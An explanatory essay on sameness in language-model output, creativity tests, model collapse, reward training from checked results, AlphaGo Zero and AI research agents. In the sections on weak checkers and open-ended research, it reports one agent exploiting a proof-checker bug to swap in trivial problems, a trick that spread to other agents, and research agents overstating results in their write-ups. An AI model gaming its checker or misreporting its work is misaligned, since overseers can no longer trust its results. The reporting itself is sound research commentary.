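Jiang and colleagues measured sameness on a large scale. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and put each one 50 times to more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is

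cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity score equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction, and is close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

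Answers to different requests had similarity scores of only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues say this is not a matched comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary however original they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. It uses answers from 43 of the original models. The typical similarity between these answers was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Some sameness therefore remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

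Schaeffer and colleagues also found a river in 90 per cent of the original answers about time. But people have used that image since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often they choose it today. The researchers tried to collect human answers online for comparison but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of them.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided both problems by asking for single words and comparing them with human answers from about 2004. It gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the answers given. When asked only to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

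Parikh had records of the first answer that American undergraduates gave for each of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers, compared with 36 per cent of the students'.

| Answer | Share of model answers | Share of people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Orange, as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, as a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
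| United States, as a country | 0.2% | 66% |

The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could while each model gave one word. But a more varied group of people would probably have given a wider range of answers, which would make the gap larger.

The census also counts against the idea that models simply reproduce the average of their training text. The top answer took 63 per cent of the total on average, but would have taken about 12 per cent if the models had picked among the same answers in proportion to how common each word is in ordinary text.

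### Where in training the sameness appears

In KQED's *The AI 'Hivemind'*, Jiang blames alignment, the stage at which developers tune a model's answers to what people prefer. Later studies found that much of the sameness arises earlier in training. Before preference tuning, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Parikh tested OLMo 3.1, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage. The share of its answers that matched the census favourites rose from 23 per cent after pretraining to 54 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 58 per cent after preference tuning. Reinforcement learning then barely changed it.

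Part of that jump comes from learning to answer the question, since a pretrained model often continues the text instead. So Parikh also looked at the probabilities the pretrained models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The models already ranked the census favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. Supervised fine-tuning seems mostly to bring out preferences the model already has.

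Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* by fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model with eight billion parameters on about a thousand examples, 30 of which showed how to lay out a metaphor. None of the 30 was about time, but the model still clearly favoured one comparison when asked for a metaphor about it. In separate training runs, they then added one example about time. The model readily adopted a familiar comparison, but after an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still wrote about rivers in 48 per cent of its answers. It took five to seven copies of an implausible example to change its usual answer.

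The researchers also got the same effect without fine-tuning. Given a plain opening, pretrained models compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, Llama chose a river 87 per cent of the time, and OLMo chose a thief 85 per cent of the time. That phrase made the text look like an assistant's reply, and the models continued it as one. The fine-tuning used only one model, and the experiments covered only five metaphor topics, so results may differ for other kinds of writing.

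Other evidence suggests that later training plays a larger role. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and someone called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. This is compatible with the sandwich experiment, because a model can learn things from thousands of examples that it can't learn from one.

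Models' style may become typical for different reasons than their ideas do. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared four pretrained models with their tuned versions on 24 features, such as headings and the phrase "delve into", and found no statistically significant difference. Four pairs are too few to rule out a difference, and average overuse of the features rose after tuning in three of them. Mahapatra suggests that models write in the style of explanatory documents because users mostly ask for explanations, whatever the overall style of the training text.

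### When models rewrite their own work

Small losses of variety can accumulate when a model's output becomes its next input. *Galton's Law of Mediocrity* (Keon, Karim and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 1,045 advertising ideas from the researchers' lab database. Models from five families shortened each idea by about 35, 70 and 95 per cent, then expanded the shortest version in stages. In one advertisement for car sensors, "tree people" stood for hidden dangers. The shortest version kept only the claim that the sensors detect what the driver can't see. Across the collection, metaphors and humour disappeared before facts about the product, and the models didn't recover the originals' distinctiveness when they expanded the shortened ideas. Results improved when the researchers supplied three or four cues from the original, such as a slogan or an image.

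A human editor who had to cut 95 per cent of an advertisement would also keep the product and drop the joke. A second editor who saw only the shortened version could not be expected to reinvent the tree people. The study had no human editors for comparison, and a new idea would get a lower score for similarity to the original even if it were better.

The comparison with Galton also has a problem, because regression to the mean doesn't by itself reduce variety from one generation to the next. Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, observed that very tall parents tend to have children who are tall but closer to the average. This describes what happens to extreme cases. The population as a whole doesn't become more uniform, because some shorter parents have very tall children.

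A loop between pictures and words gives clearer evidence of narrowing. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected a program that draws pictures from text to one that describes pictures, so that each description became the instruction for the next picture. They ran the loop 700 times, for 100 steps each, from varied starting points and at seven temperatures. Every run ended in one of 12 generic scenes, such as stormy lighthouses and grand interiors, which the researchers call "visual elevator music".

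*'Visual elevator music'* (Elgammal, 2026) describes one run that began with a prime minister worrying over a fragile peace deal and ended with an empty, luxurious room. Elgammal stresses that nobody retrained the models, so repeated use was enough to cause the convergence. He also notes that people and machines both lose detail when they put a picture into words. People also distort stories they pass along, but Hintze and colleagues report a more complete loss of variety in the machine loop.

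### Creativity tests

Measuring how original a single answer is requires a different test from measuring sameness across many answers. Psychologists often use the Divergent Association Task, in which people list ten words that are as different from each other as possible. Software scores the list by the average distance in meaning between the words, so "galaxy, velvet, hurricane" scores better than "cat, dog, hamster".

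Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's list was more varied than those of 96 per cent of people on this test, even though the model always chose the most likely next token. A 2024 comparison, *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, also found GPT-4 more original than its human participants on this test and two others, including one in which they had to think of new uses for everyday objects.

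The largest comparison between people and models involved about 100,000 participants. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* reports that GPT-4 scored above the human average and that Google's GeminiPro roughly matched it, but University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* says that models trailed highly creative people by a significant margin. Newer versions of GPT-4 were not consistently better, and GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists. The test scores each list separately, so giving almost the same list every time does not lower a model's score.

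Later work suggests that larger models gain less and less on this test. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* compared 35 models, from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, using 700 lists from each. Diminishing returns are compatible with a limit, but the limit would be above the average person's score, which GPT-4 had already passed.

The test may also be a poor guide to creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) argues that it measures mainly novelty, and compares models with a program that draws random words from a dictionary-like database. Random words are often far apart in meaning, but drawing them takes no creativity. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) adds that creative work also involves narrowing many ideas down to the most effective one.

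### Cropley's mathematical ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, argues that language models have a creative limit that no amount of training could remove. In his preprint, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, he argues that the way they produce text caps their creativity at the boundary between "little-c", the everyday creativity of amateurs, and "Pro-c", the creativity of professionals. He has said that expert-level creativity would need a new architecture whose ideas are not tied to past statistical patterns (University of South Australia, 2025).

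The argument starts from the standard definition of creativity, which requires a product to be both new and effective. Cropley treats a probable next word as effective and an improbable one as new. If a word has probability *p*, its effectiveness is *p* and its novelty is 1 − *p*, so its creativity is

*C* = *p*(1 − *p*) ≤ 1/4

The maximum is at *p* = 1/2. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" fits but is unoriginal, while "equation" is original but probably useless. Cropley places a score of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the boundary between amateur and professional work.

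The algebra is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful. One is that a word's probability measures its effectiveness. An unreliable model might assign a probability of only 5 per cent to the right answer to a sum. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct results can then make that answer the most probable one. The assumption also conflicts with GPT-4's word lists. Each word was the model's most likely choice, but the lists were unusual by human standards, so an idea that is probable for a model can still be new to people.

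The formula's result also depends on the unit of text. If every word in a 100-word poem has a probability of one half, each word gets the maximum score. But the whole poem has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the formula gives it a creativity of almost zero. The same would be true of a great human poem, since any long text is improbable as a whole. A work can also use ordinary words to express an original idea, as most mathematical proofs do.

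Cropley's argument needs to establish that people can make something both highly original and highly effective, while a language model has to trade originality for effectiveness, so he can't assume this in reply. Checkable tasks also provide counterexamples. Among the work of recent AI systems, Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers. The proof is new, and the computer check shows that it is correct.

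In the arts, where nobody can run such a check, the evidence is more favourable to Cropley. His ceiling would predict the gap between models and highly creative people on the word test, but so would inadequate training or poor prompts. Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* reports that many experts instead think AI's output is limited by its input, and that the standard shifts as the systems improve.

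### Training on machine-written text

AI produces a growing share of the available text. Elgammal writes that new articles on the web are now more likely to be written by AI than by people. Developers also train models on model output deliberately. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained one of its chat models on the output of a model built for step-by-step reasoning. If each new model learns mainly from the output of the last, variety can disappear over the generations, a process researchers call model collapse.

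A toy case shows how. Start with a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², such as the distribution of people's heights. Draw *n* samples, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, then draw the next *n* samples from the new distribution. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean *x̄*, and

Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² = Σ(*x*ᵢ − μ)² − *n*(*x̄* − μ)²

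On average, the first term on the right is *n*σ² and the second is σ². Dividing the difference by *n* gives an expected fitted variance of σ²(*n* − 1)/*n*. The shortfall arises because the sample mean always lies at least as close to the samples as the true mean does. After *t* rounds,

E[σₜ²] = ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᵗ σ²

With 100 samples per round, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent each round, leaving about 37 per cent of the original after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and the median run keeps only about 13 per cent. Larger samples slow the loss, and with 10,000 per round, about 99 per cent would remain after 100 rounds.

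The mean also moves by chance in every round. After 100 rounds with 100 samples each, every run has become narrow, but the means of different runs are scattered across much of the original range. Model collapse in this case therefore doesn't pull output toward the human average, let alone toward average ability.

Rare ideas are the most likely to disappear when models are trained on model output. An idea found in one document in a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If it is absent and the next model learns only from that sample, the idea can't come back. Fortier and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on model output gradually lost the rare parts of the original distribution.

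The main remedy is to keep human data. The same toy case shows how much this helps.

| Data used for each new fit | Expected variance left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the latest model | 37% |
| 90 samples from the latest model and 10 new human ones | About 95% |
| The original 100 human samples plus all model samples so far | More than 98% |

Ten human samples in each round are enough to stop the decline, because they keep pulling the distribution back toward the original. Keeping all the old data works even better here, because each new batch has less influence than the last. Real text is more complicated than a normal distribution, but this simpler case explains why collapse depends on which data developers discard.

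Developers can't always get new human text easily. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors and failed, which shows that even paying people may not produce human writing. Archives from before chatbots will remain, but they contain nothing about later events. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage of good data by training on data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. For example, a program that tries to control a simulated robot produces information about what works that was not in its training text.

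Checking the output is another remedy, but its effect depends on what the check selects for. Software that rejects faulty proofs adds information from outside the model and can keep an unusual proof as readily as a common one. A filter that selects for familiarity discards unusual work. In the toy case, keeping only the half of the samples nearest the mean would cut the variance to about 14 per cent of its original value in one round. A developer who used typical raters to clean up machine-written stories could therefore make the problem worse.

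Results from DeepSeek's models suggest that a loss of variety need not be permanent. In the census, the chat model trained on reasoning output often gave the same answer all eight times. A later version, trained further with a different method, was the third most unusual of the 105 models. Much of the difference came from more varied sampling, and it narrowed when Parikh requested a temperature of zero.

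### How familiar answers can hide ability

Models can give identical answers at any level of ability. If 105 models all say that 17 × 23 is 391, their agreement reflects accuracy. When asked to name a tree, they can all say "oak" without being any less accurate, because any tree would be a correct answer.

Better instructions can recover some of the variety. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35, though the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for a range of possible answers with a probability for each, which draws out less likely ones. But simply asking for something unusual can produce another cliché. When Parikh asked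 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were durian and 34 per cent rambutan.

Most people will not experiment like this, and some can't change the settings. Of the 105 model services in the census, 47 seemed to ignore a request for a temperature of zero. Trying another assistant may not help much either. Parikh compares asking three of them to drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. A baker who asks for a contract to sell the shop may therefore get a standard template. A solicitor who tells the same model about the landlord's right to cancel the lease may get a much better draft, and the baker would have no reason to suspect the model could write it.

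## Learning from checked results instead of human examples

In the chess example, two players who shared a blunder outvoted the one who always found the good move. A machine that learns from results can avoid this problem. If a program can check which move leads to a win, training can reward that move even if few people would have played it.

### How a checker replaces the example

In reinforcement learning on results, a checker scores the model's attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. For a maths problem, the checker may only compare the final answer with the correct one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the quantity that training maximises as

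*J* = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)]

where *r* is 1 if answer *y* to problem *x* passes the check and 0 if it fails. The formula contains no human solution, so two correct answers earn the same reward even if one of them uses a method that nobody has published.

A common version, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. The training signal for attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

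Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a signal of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, all eight fail more than 99 per cent of the time.

The method therefore works only if some attempts succeed. Pretraining on human text can make that possible, and so can the kind of look-ahead search that strengthened the chess program Allie.

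### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, relied on search alone. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. The rules determine who has won, so the result can be checked with certainty. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues noted in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human expert data may limit how well systems trained to copy it can perform. Their program started from random play and never trained on human games.

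For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. Before playing, the program explores 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each step of a continuation, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √(Σ *N*) / (1 + *N*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result the search has found so far for move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for that move, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* is a constant. At first, the network's probabilities mostly determine which moves the search tries. As the number of tries grows, the results matter more, so the search can still choose a move that the network underrated.

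Training then adjusts the network to match what the search found. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the penalty is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

where *z* is the winner of the game (+1 or −1), *v* is the network's forecast, π(*a*) is the share of the search's tries that went to move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the network's probability. The logarithm is the same penalty as in pretraining, but the target is the program's own search instead of a person's choice. The search usually picks much stronger moves than the network would alone. Each round therefore gives the network a better player to imitate, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

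Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on amateur games from an online Go server. They then tested how well each network predicted the moves and winners of professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play for 3 days, same size | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play for 40 days, larger | 51.3% | 0.180 |

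The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program, with a network of the same size, was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. A test that scored Go programs by their agreement with professionals would have ranked the weaker program higher.

The researchers also rated several versions of the program on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning.

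| Program | Starting point | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random play | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Random play | 3,055 |

After three days of training without human games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. That result exaggerates the benefit of doing without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had two improvements to its network's design, each of which raised its rating by about 600 points. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but started from human games and had some hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero's final version beat it by 89 games to 11.

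Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was roughly as strong as the program that had beaten the European champion, so it was far above the average player. But it was rated nearly 700 points below AlphaGo Lee, which had lost a game to Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best professionals therefore depended on searching while it played, which is relevant to the single-model claim.

Google DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. The program rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to favor variations that were new to them. It learned about ladders, long chains of forced captures, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early.

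Go suits this method unusually well because the program knew the rules exactly and could play millions of games, 29 million in its longest training run. A law firm can't get nearly as many results by signing contracts and waiting to see which ones hold up in court.

### Does reward training add ability to a language model?

Language models start from a pretrained base model rather than from random play, because a random string of tokens is almost never a correct proof. Yue and colleagues suspect that this starting point also limits them. Most attempts stay close to what the base model would write, so training mainly rewards solutions it could already have produced. If so, a limit set by human text would remain after training on results.

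Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Reward training raises its success rate on A to 90 per cent, but the model now always uses an approach that fails on B. The averages over the two problems are as follows.

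| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems for someone willing to check 100 answers.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual problems, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Trained models did better on the first attempt, but base models typically overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, they followed a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems.

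| Training steps | 1 attempt, training problems | 1 attempt, new problems | 256 attempts, training problems | 256 attempts, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

On the training problems, the model's success on a single attempt more than quadrupled, while the share of them it could solve within 256 attempts fell slightly. In another comparison, a base model solved 23 of 30 problems from a contest for strong high-school students, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed.

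Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. A lack of capacity doesn't explain it either, because when developers trained a similar model on a stronger model's written reasoning, it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The network could hold better methods than reward training had found.

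How much this matters depends on what counts as ability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. But a baker who needs a contract won't read 256 drafts, and couldn't tell which one was good. For most users, a model that goes from being right once in 200 attempts to nine times in ten has gained the ability to do the task.

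Gains in reliability at each step also compound over long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in a million, and even with 256 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is only about 1 in 4,000. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the chance of completing the proof in one attempt rises to 36 per cent. The base model could already do each step, but it would almost never have completed the whole proof. Short contest problems are therefore a poor test of new abilities of this kind.

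The most direct reply is *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which defends the opposite conclusion for training that uses a curriculum, meaning a planned order of problems, typically from easier to harder. A curriculum can help when all eight attempts at a problem fail and the model learns nothing. Practice on easier problems that share steps with a hard one may raise the model's chance of solving the hard one until some attempts succeed.

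Yue and colleagues describe the limit as one of current methods, and suggest that larger training runs, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment could overcome it. When they increased the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32, results at high *k* improved slightly, though the base model stayed ahead. The longest run in their table had 450 steps. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 the stages after pretraining, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, had started to use at least as much computing power as pretraining. Findings from small models and short runs may not hold at that scale.

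The dispute therefore remains open in 2026, but neither answer puts the ceiling near the human average. If reward training can only make a base model's best attempts routine, the limit is the best of about a thousand attempts by a model trained on a great deal of expert work. In the contest, the base model's best attempts correctly answered 23 of 30 problems that would defeat most adults. Several AI systems also proved theorems in 2026 that no person had proved, so they had no finished human proof to copy.

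Search could loosen the limit further, as it did in Go. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a language model could use extra computing power to reason and search, and that developers could then train the next model on the improved answers. They add that today's models stop improving fairly quickly as reasoning time increases, so the gain from each round may be small.

### When the checker is weak or missing

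Learning from checked results depends on the checker. Genewein and colleagues use "evaluation problem" to mean the difficulty of producing feedback fast, detailed and reliable enough to keep improving a general AI, especially once people can no longer judge its work. They expect progress to stall or degenerate without such feedback.

A faulty checker can be worse than a slow one, because training rewards any answer that passes. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of writing a correct proof and a 5 per cent chance of exploiting a bug that makes the checker accept an invalid one. If training raises both chances in proportion until every attempt passes, five out of six accepted proofs will be invalid.

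Genewein and colleagues describe such a case. Researchers set a group of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to other agents. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

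One proposed remedy is to have AI systems generate new tests, for instance by having one system set problems for another. Another is to use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are hard to satisfy with a trick. But it may take months to learn whether a scientific result is valuable, so the model gets few rewards to learn from, whereas AlphaGo Zero got a result after every game of Go.

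### Tests on open-ended research

AI research is a useful test of this weakness because it mixes tasks that software can score with choices that it can't. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that falls between the two. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human-written paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

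The agents ran on leading recent models and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, but the best result was only 15 per cent of the human method's gain. For example, if the human method raised a score from 40 to 60, the best agent would raise it to 43. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups.

The agents could measure whether a method worked, so the lack of a checker does not explain why they fell short. But each check was expensive, and someone has to think of a new method before it can be tested. The standard was also high, because Epoch AI compared the agents with a successful, published idea. Many human researchers would find nothing with the same budget. The result shows a gap between these models and the best recent human work, but it is little evidence of how they compare with the average adult, who could not have started the task.

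In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed score. They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

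They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled the human authors', but the agents dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that a few unsuccessful signals could not show that no useful signal existed. In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their usage budget unspent.

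This profile surprised even specialists. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 of their collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The median respondent gave the agents a 30 per cent chance of producing an acceptable paper.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred approach to the question. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model doesn't seem to fully explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

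### How far the gains carry over

Gains from training can stop carrying over even to similar problems. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the first 150 steps of training helped almost as much on new problems as on the training problems. Over the next 300 steps, success on a single attempt rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones.

Technical skills appear to carry over well to larger projects. An agent that has learned to write programs that pass tests can also set up an experiment, find out why it crashed and run it again, because each of these steps gives quick feedback. Agents have beaten human experts at several research tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model more efficiently. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports one run in which an agent beat the solution from a prominent 2025 conference paper, though agents couldn't do this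 reliably. When the AI company Prime Intellect tested newer models on a scored research task without internet access, the best techniques they used all resembled published methods, and no run produced a fundamentally new one.

Judgement about what to try, when to give up and whether a result matters has carried over less. A score on a fixed task doesn't reward these choices directly, because whoever designed the task has already made most of them. Contract drafting also combines checkable work with judgement. Software can check that every defined term has a definition and that the dates agree, so a model could practise this millions of times. But whether a clause protects the buyer of a bakery when the landlord cancels the lease may become clear only years later, in a lawsuit. To teach models that part of the work, developers still depend mostly on human examples and raters.

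A reliable AI reviewer would change this, since developers could use its verdicts as rewards. Kirgis and colleagues found some encouraging evidence. The agents' own AI reviewers never accepted the papers in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the reviewers listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

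## Whether AI can go beyond human concepts

Even a perfect reviewer could only choose among the ideas a model produces. If a model can only rearrange ideas people already have, reward training will make it faster and more reliable but never take it past human knowledge. This is the strongest current argument for a ceiling. It comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, although the company assumes in its own safety plans that there is no ceiling.

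### The no-human-ceiling assumption

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AI. They assume that AI abilities will keep improving after they match those of the most capable person at a given task, which is a much higher bar than the median adult or even the typical expert.

They support the assumption with three claims. One is that AI already outperforms everyone at several tasks. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. With a gap that large, the program should score about 98.8 per cent of the points against that player. AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, is more accurate than the best scientists.

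They also claim that AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks. Their main example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. It ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and was more accurate than people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science.

Finally, they claim that there is no principled reason for progress to stop at the level of the best humans. They looked for one and found none, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". They add that programs such as AlphaFold seem to work very differently from people, so the limits of human thinking need not apply to them.

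The chess and protein results settle the question only for tasks with a clear measure of success. The case for generality relies on extrapolating a trend, and o1 was still well below the best people on most tasks. Shah and colleagues did not find the kind of argument they were looking for, but a later report from the same company describes one. Three people, including DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, co-wrote both.

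The safety plan by Shah and colleagues had also left room for that argument. It covers concepts that a model learns in training, even ones that people find hard to understand. It leaves models that can form new concepts after training, as people can throughout their lives, to future research on superintelligence.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues call the argument the abstraction barrier and credit it to one of their co-authors, Alexander Lerchner. They present it as a hypothesis that may or may not turn out to matter. It has four steps:

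1. Today's models learn mainly from text, in which people have already sorted the world into concepts such as force, debt or infection.
2. Training on that text teaches a model to absorb and recombine those concepts, but gives it no way to form new ones from raw observations. Lerchner's reason is that computation only manipulates symbols, and that connecting symbols with the physical world takes someone who experiences it.
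3. Going far beyond human ability requires new concepts.
4. A single model could therefore stop near human level. It would be superhuman only in speed and memory.

On this view, models have passed one test after another because people designed the tests using concepts they already had. If so, rapid progress up to the limits of human knowledge is not evidence that progress will continue at the same speed beyond them.

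The answer depends largely on what counts as a new concept. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes combining existing units from inventing new ones, and describes a new unit as one that lets us compress observations that previously looked irregular. For example, someone who has Kepler's concept of an elliptical orbit can reproduce a table of a thousand positions of Mars relative to the Sun quite accurately from six numbers.

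*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) uses an example from physics in which the old concepts failed completely. In the nineteenth-century theory of the light inside a hot oven, every mode of vibration has the same average energy, *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. The number of modes grows with the square of the frequency ν, so the total energy comes out infinite. In 1900 Max Planck avoided this by assuming that energy comes in packets of size *h*ν, which changes the average energy of a mode to

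*h*ν / (exp(*h*ν/*kT*) − 1)

This falls toward zero at high frequencies, so the total is finite. No value of *k* except zero could have fixed the old formula. The paper argues that Planck's step replaced the known rules, so it was neither a deduction from them nor a generalisation from repeated cases. It cites a similar argument by Zahavy about Einstein's general relativity. Zahavy argues that language models handle the vocabulary of physics without the bodily experience that gives it meaning.

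Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the model, but nobody alive in 1680 could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries to get from Newton's laws to general relativity, and they had telescopes, laboratories and the work of several generations of colleagues. A fairer test would give the model instruments and time, and start by having it invent calculus. If it still failed after a long effort, that would suggest a weakness specific to machines.

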